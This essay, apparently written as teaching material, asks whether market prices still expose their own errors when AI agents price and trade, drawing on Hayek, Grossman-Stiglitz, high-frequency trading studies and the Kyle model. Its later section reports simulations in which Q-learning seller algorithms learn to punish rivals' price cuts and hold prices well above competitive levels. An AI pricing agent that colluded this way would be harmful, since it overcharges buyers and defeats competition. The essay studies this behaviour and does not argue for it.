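# Whether prices still expose their own errors when AI agents set them

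## How a price can show that something is wrong

Economists treat prices as a source of information because people who know different things about supply, demand or a company's prospects all affect the same price when they buy and sell. When a price is wrong, someone who notices can usually make money from the error. A shop can undercut an overpriced rival, and an investor can sell a share that she thinks is worth less than its price. Both actions move the price closer to where it should be, without anyone having to order the correction.

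Software has set prices and traded securities for decades, mostly by following rules that people wrote. Newer software works out its own pricing strategy by trial and error, or processes the news and picks what to buy. Whether wrong prices are still exposed when such software sets prices and trades depends on what exposed them when people did.

### Prices as a source of information

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), while arguing against central planning. He argued that the facts a planner would need are scattered among many people. One person knows of an idle machine, another of a half-empty ship, another of a local surplus, and little of this reaches a statistical office. Hayek called the price system "a kind of machinery for registering change", and he used tin as his example. Whether a new use for tin appears or a source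 of supply disappears, its price rises. Manufacturers who have heard of neither event use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the prices of the substitutes then rise too.

For one of those manufacturers, the price of tin is an error signal, meaning an observable quantity that changes when a belief, plan or valuation is wrong. She planned her year on the belief that tin was plentiful. That is no longer true, and her costs rise before she learns why. The price can reveal her mistake because the people who moved it had different facts from hers. An error signal is independent when the people or processes behind it do not share the error that it should reveal. If she had instead asked her own purchasing department, and it had relied on the same outdated report that she had used, its answer would have confirmed her mistake.

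Hayek said much less about what happens when the price of tin is wrong. He granted that adjustments are probably never perfect and that prices work less well as they grow more rigid. He also praised the arbitrageur, who profits from differences between local prices and so narrows them. But the less accurate the price is, the less well it guides the manufacturer, so somebody must have a reason to correct it.

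The same dependence exists in financial markets. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) surveys research on why share prices affect what companies do, even though most trading takes place between investors and sends no money to the company. It explains that people learn from prices when making decisions. If the share price falls after a manager announces a takeover, he may cancel the deal, because investors may know more than he does about the target, the industry or the competition, even if he knows his own firm best. Rating agencies respond to share prices, and their ratings affect how easily a firm can borrow. Bank regulators also watch market prices closely. Shareholders link managers' pay to the share price, so it influences even managers who learn nothing from it. A wrong price can therefore stop a good project or make it hard for a sound firm to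 borrow.

Bond and colleagues also point out that acting on a price can reduce what the price reveals. Suppose a bank's shares are worth 70 when its loans are sound and 40 when they are bad, and a government rescue would add 30. If traders expect a rescue whenever the loans are bad, the shares trade at 70 in both cases, and the regulator cannot tell from the price whether a rescue is necessary. Theoretical work in their survey shows that a decision maker in this position needs some information of her own. But in other models they survey, a regulator who can draw on market prices has less reason to gather separate information, and sometimes ends up knowing less in total.

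### What counts as an error

Mispricing is the gap between a price and a benchmark. For an asset, the benchmark is what the asset eventually pays. For a good, it is the competitive price, roughly the price sellers would reach if each did all it could to win customers from the others.

This is a narrow notion of error. Shares in a coal company can trade at exactly what its future dividends are worth while smoke from its plants makes the neighbours ill. The shares are then not mispriced, although many people would say that society puts the wrong value on coal. An investor who is right about the harm from the smoke earns nothing from that knowledge unless the smoke comes to affect the dividends, so profit-seeking traders have no particular reason to make prices reflect what a society ought to value.

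A gap between a contract's price and its payoff doesn't prove that the price was a misjudgement, because payoffs involve luck. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins trades at 70 cents, and the candidate loses. The price was off by 70 cents, but it may still have been the best estimate available to anyone. Errors of judgement show up only across many such contracts. If traders judged well, about seven in ten of the contracts that traded at 70 cents should pay.

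### Posted prices and traded prices

A posted price is one that a seller sets and buyers accept or refuse, as in a supermarket or on an online marketplace. A traded price results from many parties buying and selling, as on a stock exchange. Different people correct errors in each kind of price.

If a shop charges $15 for something that would cost $10 under competition, a customer who knows this can refuse to buy, but she cannot push the price down by betting against it. The effective correction comes from a rival who sells the same thing for $12. There may be only two or three rivals, and each would also earn more if everybody charged $15. By contrast, anyone with money and an account can help push down the price of a share that trades at $15 but is worth $10. Owners can sell it, and others can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later, they hope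 for less. Anyone who buys at $15 loses money to somebody, so traders do not all benefit from high prices the way sellers of a good do.

Some prices, such as a market maker's, are corrected partly by opposing traders and partly by competitors. A market maker is a dealer that quotes prices at which it will buy and sell, and adjusts them to the orders it receives. Opposing traders correct the level of its quotes, but the gap between its buying and selling prices is more like a shop's profit margin, and the pressure to narrow it has to come from other market makers.

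### Four conditions for a price to expose its own error

The term "AI agent" covers several different kinds of software. A fixed-rule algorithm follows a programmer's instructions, such as keeping a price one dollar below the cheapest rival's, and its mistakes are the programmer's. A reinforcement learner tries out prices or orders and shifts towards those that earned more. Q-learning, a common version in pricing research, keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, without necessarily estimating what the product is worth. A language-model agent is built around a model trained on large amounts of text, such as Claude or GPT. It can read news and company reports, estimate value, and place an order through other software.

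An error in a price becomes apparent if someone does not share the error, that person can act on the disagreement, the price responds, and the outcome is eventually known. AI agents could make each of these conditions more or less likely to hold.

For a market price to reveal an error, someone must not share that error. Even a market with a million traders may have no such person if they all work from the same faulty data. AI agents make it easier for outsiders to take part. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding tool to build a system that takes in news, estimates probabilities and trades on prediction markets. Such outsiders might bring in knowledge that banks lack. But the same commentary claims that virtually all such systems run on a few underlying models. If so, a thousand new traders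 may add only one new opinion, and their errors may be correlated. The commentary offers no data for "virtually all", but the concern would remain even if the claim were inexact. Where sellers post prices, those prices can be too high without any seller being mistaken. Buyers then need a rival seller who would gain more from undercutting the others than from going along with them.

Being able to act on a pricing error takes money, access and an incentive. Software can watch thousands of prices around the clock, including many that no person would find worth the time. But a trader who has spotted an error may prefer not to act on it. Bond and colleagues describe a speculator with bad news about a company. If she sells, the price falls, the manager notices and fixes the problem, and the company's value rises, which reduces her profit from selling. She may therefore decide not to trade. A buyer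 with good news doesn't have this problem, because she gains when the manager acts on what her buying reveals. Bad news can therefore be slower to enter the price, even among capable traders. Reinforcement learners might hold back for a different reason, if they learn from experience that aggressive pricing or trading is unprofitable (this is called algorithmic collusion).

The price responds correctly only if other traders interpret what they see. Galanis (2026) describes the sequence in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*. A trader who thinks a security is worth less than its price sells. The others see the price fall, work out what the seller might have known, combine this with their own information, and trade in turn, until the price reflects everything they collectively knew. Each step requires a trader to reason about what other people know. An agent that ignored price movements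 would break the sequence, and one that treated every movement as news would pass on other traders' mistakes. Galanis treats whether language-model agents can do this reasoning as an open question and tests it by experiment. The response is simpler for posted prices, where a seller that charges more than its rivals cuts its price or loses customers. Software can reprice in seconds where a shop once took weeks. On Hayek's view of rigid prices, this ought to be an improvement, though less clearly so if a rival can match every discount before any customer notices it.

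Outcomes eventually show which traders were right, such as whether an election contract pays out or a bond is repaid. Shares have no final date, but companies report earnings. An outcome will reveal a large pricing error even if nobody traded against it, but only after investors have put their money in the wrong place. Errors in the prices of goods are harder to detect because no later event reveals the competitive price. Economists and courts have to estimate it, and they call the estimate a but-for price.

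Outcomes can also depend on the price. In one model that Bond and colleagues discuss, a speculator with no information sells a company's shares short. The manager takes the falling price for bad news and cancels a good investment, so the company really does become less valuable and the speculator profits. CNA's hydrologist imagines something similar at national scale, where thousands of AI agents misjudge an ambiguous budget, sell the country's bonds, and drive its borrowing costs so high that they cause a real crisis. Though hypothetical, this scenario shows why, when a price helps to produce an outcome, their agreement is weak evidence that the price was right. For contracts, it also matters who decides how they settle.

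### Measuring what a price reveals

Economists measure the information in a price by how much it reduces uncertainty. Price informativeness is the share of uncertainty about an asset's value that seeing its price removes:

informativeness = 1 − Var(value | price) / Var(value)

Var(value) is the variance of the asset's value before anyone looks at the price, a standard measure of how widely the possible values spread. Var(value | price) is the variance that remains after seeing the price, averaged over possible prices. The result is 0 if the price doesn't reduce the variance and 1 if it reveals the value exactly.

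If a contract pays $1 or nothing with even odds, the variance of its payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the price after trading is always either 90 or 10 cents, and those are the correct odds, the remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so informativeness is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. If the price only ever reaches 70 or 30 cents, informativeness is 1 − 0.21/0.25 = 0.16, so a move from 50 to 70 cents removes only about a sixth of the variance.

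A price can be wrong and still be informative. If a share always trades exactly $5 too high, anyone who knows about the $5 can work out the share's value from its price. Conversely, a contract that stays at 50 cents whatever happens may be priced correctly on average, but nobody can learn anything from its price. Evidence that AI traders make prices more informative therefore doesn't show that they reduce mispricing, or vice versa.

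The formula also leaves out whether the information is useful to anyone. Bond and colleagues distinguish forecasting price efficiency, which is how well a price predicts an asset's value, from revelatory price efficiency, which is how far it reveals what a decision maker needs to know. They illustrate the difference with a model in which a company will invest in a project only if its share price gives it a reason to. Traders expect no investment, so they do not research the project. The price correctly forecasts the value of a company that will not invest, but nobody finds out whether the project was good.

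### How far AI agents set prices now

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that financial firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. The committee defined advanced AI as complex deep-learning, generative and agentic systems, so the finding does not cover the fixed-rule algorithms that have traded for years. One main reason was that firms judged these systems too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to outweigh the risks. The committee expected the risks to grow, potentially rapidly, and asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets.

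Three months later, committee member Sarah Breeden gave a similar picture in *Agents of change* (2026). Trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Shoppers and merchants had so far used AI agents mainly for recommendations, with a person still completing the purchase. She also said the Bank was working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design could lead to herding.

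CNA's hydrologist objects that the committee looks at regulated firms, while private individuals build trading agents that no supervisor counts. The objection is fair, and figures from one American broker give some idea of the scale. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. An agent can use only the money in that account, and the trial version allowed it to trade only shares. It can place orders without the customer's input on each one, and Robinhood says it does not supervise or audit the agents. According to the technology news site The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, or about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Many of the accounts appear to be experiments, and some customers use theirs for research rather than trading. Asianet Newsable's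 *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours* reports that the company added a version inside its own app in September, so the July count is probably out of date.

Much larger numbers circulate about prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. The most common claim is that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets, or trading accounts, on Polymarket. CNA's commentary attributes this figure to LayerHub, an analytics platform, by way of the cryptocurrency news outlet CoinDesk. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, also credits LayerHub, in a story about Valory, a company that builds trading agents. CoinDesk's article of March 2026, *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, relies on statements by Valory's chief executive. The figure therefore spread through coverage of a company that has an interest in promoting agents. It traces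 back to LayerHub, which does not appear to have published how it distinguished agents' wallets from people's.

In an earlier version of the figure, Noda (2026) wrote in *The Great Prediction War*, a post on a blockchain company's blog, that AI agents executed over 30% of all trades. That is different from 30% of wallets, which could account for almost all of the trading or almost none, because the top 1% of Polymarket wallets hold 79.2% of the money committed, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). One person may also use several wallets, and several people may share one, according to *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which draws on 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets.

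*880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, from the analytics firm 0xinsider, reports a much lower share of bots, about 8% of 10,582 accounts. But those accounts are less than half a percent of the wallets in the larger dataset, and it is unclear how well they represent the rest.

The claim that automated accounts take much of the profit has better support. The Edge Singapore, using Polymarket's public trading records, reports that most of the winnings went to a tiny group of what look like bots. Most of these accounts are probably not language-model agents. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, describes bots that exploit speed and arbitrage, and estimates that arbitrage traders made about $40 million in a year. In a simple arbitrage trade, a bot buys "yes" at 48 cents and "no" at 49 cents on the same question, which costs 97 cents and pays a dollar whatever happens.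 The trade brings two inconsistent prices into line, much as Hayek's arbitrageur did, but a bot can make it by following fixed rules, without predicting whether the event will happen.

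## The case that profit keeps prices correct

Optimists about AI agents argue that people can profit by trading against a wrong price, and that cheap software can only increase the number who try. Amateurs can already connect trading agents to a brokerage account. When examining one more company costs almost nothing, somebody will examine the companies that no analyst could afford to follow.

The argument can hold even if most of the new agents trade badly. In a study of real prediction markets reviewed by Galanis, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) used trading behaviour alone to identify informed traders, meaning those who know something about value that isn't public. These were a small minority of traders, but only they earned the profits that an informed trader should earn, and markets with informed traders forecast better than markets without them. Bad agents lose money to good ones, and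 presumably their owners eventually switch them off.

Profit should also correct posted prices, though there the correction has to come from a rival seller. Software that scans thousands of listings for high margins makes it easier to find sellers worth undercutting, and a newcomer with no sales yet has less to lose from a lower price than established sellers do. How far extra sellers bring down high prices depends on what their pricing software has learned to do, but they do have an incentive to enter.

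### Why some error has to remain

The argument contradicts itself if it means that prices are always correct. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody could earn back the cost of research. Research would then stop, and prices could no longer reflect its findings. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) modeled this problem in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. They concluded that markets settle at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by just enough for traders to earn back the cost of the research that keeps the errors from being larger.

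Their model has a safe asset and a risky one with an uncertain value, v. Part of v is something a trader can learn by paying a cost c, and the rest is something nobody can learn. Everyone who pays receives the same signal. Those who don't pay see only the price, but they know from long experience how prices and payoffs go together. All traders have the same aversion to risk, a, and each holds

(E(v | what she knows) − R × price) / (a × Var(v | what she knows))

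units of the risky asset, where E(v | what she knows) is her best estimate of its value and R is the return on the safe asset. So she buys more when the price is further below her estimate, and more when she is surer of the estimate.

A good signal makes the informed traders buy, the price rises, and the others take the rise as good news. They can't be certain, because the amount of the asset on offer also varies for reasons that have nothing to do with value, such as a large holder needing cash. Grossman and Stiglitz show that a person who watches the price learns exactly this:

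signal − (a × Var(v | signal) / λ) × (supply − average supply)

Here λ is the share of traders who have paid for the signal. Everything after the first minus sign is noise, and it shrinks as λ grows. Many later models attribute the noise to noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to value. Theorists include these traders partly for convenience. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes them as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesized.

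Traders go on buying the signal until those who have it are no better off, after paying for it, than those who watch the price for nothing. That happens when

e^(ac) · √(Var(v | signal) / Var(v | price)) = 1

The first factor is greater than 1 and represents the cost of the signal. The second is less than 1 and represents the advantage of knowing more than the price reveals. If their product is below 1, traders do better by paying for the signal, so more of them pay. The price then reveals more, which reduces the advantage and brings the product back up to 1.

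The inverse of a is a sum of money that economists call risk tolerance. A trader with a risk tolerance of $1 million would just about accept a coin flip that either wins her $1 million or loses her $500,000. If research costs her $100,000, then ac = 0.10. Squaring the condition gives Var(v | price) / Var(v | signal) = e^0.20, or about 1.22, so a price-watcher faces about 22% more variance than an informed trader. If AI tools cut the cost of research to $50,000, ac falls to 0.05 and the gap falls to about 10.5%.

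The gain in price informativeness is more modest. If the signal removes 60% of the variance in v, the price removes about 51% when research costs $100,000 and about 56% when it costs $50,000. Halving the cost adds about five percentage points to what everyone else can learn from the price, which closes roughly half of the gap between them and the best-informed traders.

The model also addresses the worry that thousands of clueless trading agents will keep prices from reflecting what informed people know. Extra noise makes the price less informative, but this makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for it. Grossman and Stiglitz found that the two effects cancel exactly, leaving the price as informative as before. The exact cancellation probably shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it holds only while some traders remain uninformed and comes from an example with a particular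 utility function and normally distributed variables. Grossman and Stiglitz say they could not prove their conjectures in general. Still, the basic mechanism seems sound, since good traders make money from bad ones.

Cheaper research has limits in the model too. Every trader already buys the signal at some cost above zero, and lowering the cost further does not make the price more accurate. Traders who all know the same thing also have little reason to trade with one another, so Grossman and Stiglitz expect such markets to be thin. And since everyone who pays gets the same signal, additional buyers can only push the price towards that signal. In the example above, the signal leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, however many traders buy it. Reducing that share would take new facts, and AI tools may lower the cost of discovering facts less than the cost of analysing published ones.

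### What earlier automation did to prices

A change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003 gave economists a convenient test. Until then, clerks on the trading floor typed in the best buying and selling prices for each share and could barely keep up. The exchange replaced the typing with software that published a new quote whenever the list of waiting orders changed, which gave trading algorithms much faster feedback. It began with six large stocks on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched the rest on 27 May.

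*Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008 working paper; final version 2011) used this timetable to study 1,082 stocks, comparing those that already had the software with those still waiting for it. Electronic order messages rose by about 50% in the most active fifth of stocks, an increase that is hard to attribute to humans trading faster.

For the largest stocks, the quoted half-spread fell by 0.50 basis points, or hundredths of a percent. The half-spread is the distance between a dealer's quote and the midpoint of the buying and selling prices, and it averaged 5.31 basis points for these stocks over 2001–2005. The effective half-spread, which uses actual trade prices, fell by 0.17 basis points from an average of 3.67. On a $46 share these reductions are fractions of a cent, but they recur on every trade. Small stocks showed no significant effect,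 though most of them switched on the final day, so there was little to compare them with.

The spreads narrowed because quotes kept up with news better. A dealer who is slow to change a quote loses money to anyone who has heard the news first, and widens the spread to cover the loss. After the change, each trade was followed by a smaller price movement, which suggests that algorithms were revising their quotes before better-informed traders could exploit them. The optimists would predict roughly this for the level of a price.

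Hendershott and colleagues expected automation to bring in competitors and reduce the margin that dealers keep, but revenue per trade rose for those who supplied quotes in large and medium-sized stocks. The researchers suggest that the best algorithms may have faced little competition at first because rivals needed time and money to build their own. Entry was open in principle, but for a while at least it was too slow to pass the whole gain on to investors.

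*High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2013; final version 2014) looked more directly at whether fast traders correct errors. It used Nasdaq records of trading in 120 stocks during 2008 and 2009, which timed each trade to the millisecond and showed whether one of 26 high-frequency trading firms was on either side. The paper used a statistical model to split each price movement into a permanent part, which it treated as information, and a temporary part that later reversed, which it treated as pricing error. For example, if a pension fund sells a large block of shares and the price dips briefly before recovering, the dip counts as pricing error.

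The high-frequency firms traded in the direction of permanent price movements and against temporary ones, both on average and on the most volatile days. They did this with orders that accepted another trader's quote, and these orders made money even after the spread and trading fees. Their standing offers tended to lose money to better-informed traders, but income from the spread and exchange rebates covered the losses. A seminar abstract from Imperial College London, however, attributes 60–80% of price discovery to high-frequency traders, primarily through their standing offers (limit orders).

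This is close to the ideal finding for the optimists, since firms profited by trading against errors and the errors shrank. But the firms' advantage lasted only three or four seconds. A manager deciding on a takeover gains very little from a share price that is right four seconds sooner, and Weller (2018) found that algorithmic trading can even discourage the slower research that the manager would want prices to reflect. Brogaard and colleagues also note that they cannot know how other traders would have behaved without the high-frequency firms. Those traders might have corrected the same errors a little later.

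Neither study is about AI agents in the current sense. Most of the algorithms appear, from the descriptions, to have followed fixed rules, such as splitting large orders into small ones, tracking an average price, or cancelling an offer when the market moved. People had worked out the strategies, and the software carried them out faster. The results therefore support the claim that faster correction is profitable, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens when software chooses the strategy or makes its own estimate of what a company is worth.

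### Hedge funds that use generative AI

The best evidence on newer tools comes from Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*. Hedge funds rarely disclose how they use AI, so the researchers inferred it from the funds' shareholdings. They gave ChatGPT the transcripts of companies' earnings calls and asked 14 questions about each, such as whether the company expected its revenue to change over the next quarter. They measured a fund company's reliance on generative AI by how much the answers helped explain changes in its holdings, beyond what five ordinary variables, such as a stock's size and past return, already explained.

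The sample covers 644 hedge fund companies from 2016 to the third quarter of 2024. By this measure, about 21% of them used generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and close to 60% in 2024. Once the tools were available, companies that relied on them more earned higher risk-adjusted returns, and no such link existed before. The difference was 2–4% a year. The abstract describes this as the gap between adopters and non-adopters, but the calculation compares a company at the 25th percentile of reliance with one at the 75th.

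The strength of this evidence depends on how well funds' reliance on ChatGPT can be measured. Goyal (2025), discussing *Generative AI and Asset Management*, thought the approach clever and reasonable but called this measurement the biggest challenge. A fund whose own analysts read the same transcripts and reached the same conclusions would look like a user. Sheng and colleagues estimate that this misclassifies only about 2% of funds, because few funds looked like users before 2021. But a fifth of funds looked like users in 2022, which is a little surprising because the public could use ChatGPT only from the end of November. The paper notes that programmers had access to the underlying model from March, and it reports a similar figure from a survey, though the survey covered only 45 funds and took place in 2025.

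The estimate has also changed between drafts. Sheng and colleagues gave 1.8–3.5% in May 2025, and HKU Business School's page for *Generative AI and Asset Management* gives 3–5%. All versions find an effect in the same direction, but its precise size is uncertain.

If the result is right, it both supports and weakens the optimists' case. A fund earns an abnormal return by buying shares before their price rises by more than their risk would justify, so the tools were helping funds to find pricing errors. But if competition removed errors as soon as anyone could see them, a fund could not have earned an extra 2–4% a year by reading public transcripts with ChatGPT, a cheap and publicly available tool.

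Grossman and Stiglitz's argument can reconcile the two if the main cost of using generative AI was something other than the subscription. Sheng and colleagues found that large, old and active hedge fund companies gained from generative AI, while small, young and less active ones did not. Investment companies that run no hedge funds also showed no clear benefit. The gains were several times larger at hedge fund companies that had been hiring people with AI skills before ChatGPT came out. The extra return may therefore be payment for expertise that is still scarce, or a temporary windfall that will disappear as others catch up. In either case, access to the tool was not enough to enable every company to correct prices with it.

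There are signs that prices did improve. Share prices typically react too little to earnings news at first, then drift in the same direction for weeks. In the study, stocks held more heavily by AI-reliant hedge funds reacted more strongly on the day of the announcement and the day after, and drifted less over roughly the next two months. In 2022 these stocks also had wider gaps between buying and selling prices, especially on earnings days, as one would expect if dealers feared better-informed customers. By 2024, when most of the hedge funds seemed to be using the tools, the extra gap on earnings days had gone, which is consistent with an informational advantage fading as more traders acquire it.

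An older generation of AI funds may show how long a trading advantage takes to fade. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, identified hedge funds whose own descriptions mention using AI to predict prices. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary by the NBER, the American research organisation that circulated the paper, these funds beat others by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017. After that the difference was indistinguishable from zero, even for funds that had adopted AI early. The monthly advantage shrank by about 0.06 points a year, and at that rate an advantage of half a point would disappear in roughly eight years.

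Competition is the natural explanation for why this edge disappeared by 2017, though not the only one. The AI funds held only about $12 billion in 2024, mostly trading popular instruments across many markets, so their own orders are very unlikely to have corrected all those prices. Other traders may have learned the same methods without advertising them, or the early results may have been partly luck. The loss of this edge doesn't contradict the later gains that Sheng and colleagues report, because they studied funds that picked individual stocks with a different kind of tool. But if the newer edge fades at a similar rate, errors that AI can already detect could remain in prices for years.

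### When the correct trader runs out of money

The main objection to this argument, raised by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), is that a trader who is right about a price can run out of money before the price corrects.

Suppose a trader has $1 million and is sure that a share trading at $15 is worth $10. She borrows and sells 100,000 shares, and stands to make $500,000. If the price first climbs to $25, she has lost her whole $1 million. Her broker will close the position (in practice, well before that point) by buying 100,000 shares, which pushes the price even further from $10. If she had sold only 20,000 shares, she could have held on until the price reached $65, but she would have made at most $100,000 and done much less to correct the price. Prudent traders therefore make small bets, which leave large errors uncorrected.

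Shleifer and Vishny were most concerned with professionals who invest other people's money. Clients can't easily tell a manager who is right too early from one who is wrong, so they withdraw their money when they see losses. The manager then has to close positions just when the price is furthest from value, which weakens correction when the opportunity for profit is greatest. An AI agent may be immune to panic, but its owner's clients are not, and the agent is still subject to the broker's rules.

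Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that the price can be corrected without any single trader surviving. If selling at $15 was attractive, selling at $25 is more so, and when entry is open, others with fresh money can replace a trader who is forced out and sell at the better price. Anyone who already owns the share can sell it without borrowing. The traders keeping the price too high also need money to do so, and in time they lose it.

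The danger is also much smaller for some kinds of error. A high-frequency firm that expects a price to revert within seconds has little to fear from clients. On a prediction market, a trader who thinks a "yes" contract at 70 cents is too expensive can buy "no" at about 30 cents. Her money is tied up until the contract settles, which may take a long time, but she can't lose more than the 30 cents, and because she has paid in full, no broker can force her to sell early.

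The reply is weaker for an overpriced share with no settlement date. The error can last for months or years, and nobody knows how far it will grow. New traders have to bet against the price just after the same bet has ruined others. They also have to believe the price is wrong, and they would have no reason to sell if their software valued the share the same way as the crowd's.

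## The case that learning agents stop competing errors away

Software that learns by trial and error may not correct a wrong price even when it could gain by doing so, contrary to what the optimists assume. In simulations, sellers' algorithms have learned not to undercut a rival's high price, and traders' algorithms have learned to trade on only part of their information. The resulting prices are wrong, and in some of these markets no participant could earn more by correcting them.

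### How Q-learning works

The best-known experiments use Q-learning, partly because it is simple enough for researchers to see what the algorithm has learned. The algorithm starts with no knowledge of costs, customers or rivals. It keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from that action in that situation. For a shop, the situation might be the prices that it and its rival charged yesterday, and the actions might be the prices it could charge today.

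After each action, the algorithm updates one cell:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar earned next period. The last term matters most here because it makes an action's estimated value depend on the situation the action leads to.

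Suppose two shops both charge $12, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. One shop's table gives 100 for staying at $12. That estimate is stable, because the shop earns 5 each period and 5 + 0.95 × 100 = 100. The table gives 101 for cutting to $11, so the algorithm cuts and earns 8 as customers switch. But the rival usually responds with a cut of its own, so the highest estimate in the new situation is only 95. The cut was therefore worth 8 + 0.95 × 95 = 98.25, and the estimate for cutting falls to 0.85 × 101 + 0.15 × 98.25, or about 100.6. After two more cuts with the same result, it is 99.9, which is below the 100 for staying. The algorithm then leaves the price at $12, although nothing in its table represents a price war or a rival's motives.

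With probability ε, the algorithm picks an action at random (exploration). Otherwise it picks the action with the highest estimate (exploitation). Without exploration, it would never learn much about the other actions. Researchers usually start ε at 1 and shrink it according to ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β sets the speed. If β is 0.000004, the algorithm still chooses at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million. Once exploration has nearly stopped, a wrong estimate for an action the algorithm no longer takes can persist indefinitely.

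A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually if it explores enough. Two Q-learners that learn at the same time have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the environment the other is learning. Researchers therefore have to run simulations to find out what happens.

### Sellers that punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulate a market in which two Q-learning sellers offer similar but not identical products. The sellers set prices simultaneously each period and remember only the previous period's prices. Each can choose from 15 prices, so its table has 225 rows, one for each pair of remembered prices, and 3,375 cells. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in the current period by changing its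 own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge around 1.9.

They measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and a gain of 100% means the sellers earn as much as a monopolist. Calvano and colleagues simulated 1,000 markets for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The average gain ranged from 70% to 90%, and was 85% for the combination they examined most closely.

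The algorithms might have earned high profits because they had learned to collude, or because they were poor learners that had failed to discover undercutting. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, and then let both carry on as they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next period. In markets that had settled at 1.78, the rival's price fell to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. This short price war made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

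After small price cuts, both algorithms went even lower in the next period, including the one that had made the cut. This makes sense as a punishment that both algorithms have learned to expect, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point after a disturbance would not lower prices further.

When the researchers made punishment impossible by giving the algorithms no memory of past prices, the algorithms priced almost competitively. They did the same when they gave little weight to the future. At a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain was only 16%, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for most of that.

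A price of 1.78 is about a fifth above the competitive level, yet a seller that undercuts it earns less. In about half of the markets that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, each algorithm's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's. Across all of those markets, the algorithms fell short of the best reply by an average of 0.2% of profits. A cleverer seller could therefore hardly do better against the same rival, so there is no profit from undercutting to correct the price.

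Adding sellers weakens the algorithms' collusion but doesn't eliminate it. The profit gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, such collusion was frequent with two sellers, rare with three, and almost unknown with four or more. The algorithms' profit gain may have fallen partly because they had more to learn, since a third seller enlarges each table to around 50,000 cells. With more exploration, three sellers achieved a gain of almost 75%.

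The results were more encouraging for optimists when one of the sellers kept leaving the market and coming back. The profit gain dropped below 60%, punishments became mild, and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable share of cases. This fits the view that newcomers keep posted prices accurate, though prices were still far from competitive.

The algorithms learn slowly, which is a serious limitation. At the middle of the range of settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half if they change prices every minute. Calvano and colleagues note that prices started to rise much earlier, but they regard the time scale as an open issue. They also say that little is known about the software firms actually use. The experiment shows what simple learning algorithms can do, but evidence from real markets is needed to tell whether commercial ones behave the same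 way.

### How much competing traders reveal

An informed trader's order is the stock exchange equivalent of a price cut. It moves the price towards the asset's value and leaves less profit for other informed traders. Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) provides the standard model for working out how much information would be lost if informed traders traded less.

The model's asset has an average value of m, but its actual value this time is v. Informed traders know v. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price at its best estimate of the value given that total. Net buying might come from people with good news, so the market maker raises the price by some amount, k, for each share that traders want to buy on balance:

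price = m + k × total net orders

Kyle's original model has one informed trader, but the extension to N of them is short. If the others together buy X shares, a trader who buys x can expect a profit of

x × (v − m − k(X + x))

which is largest when x = (v − m − kX) / 2k. Since all N informed traders face the same problem, each buys the same amount, so X = (N − 1)x. Substituting this gives

x = (v − m) / ((N + 1)k)

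Their combined order is N times as large, and it moves the price N/(N+1) of the way from m to v. Suppose a share is usually worth $100, but the informed traders know it is worth $110. A single informed trader moves the price to $105 on average. She stops there because buying more would raise the price of every share in her order. Ten competing traders move it to about $109.09, because each ignores how her buying raises the price for the other nine.

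The same fraction measures price informativeness. Because the price is the market maker's best estimate, its variance equals its covariance with the value, which is N/(N+1) × Var(v). That leaves Var(v)/(N+1) unexplained, so

informativeness = N / (N + 1)

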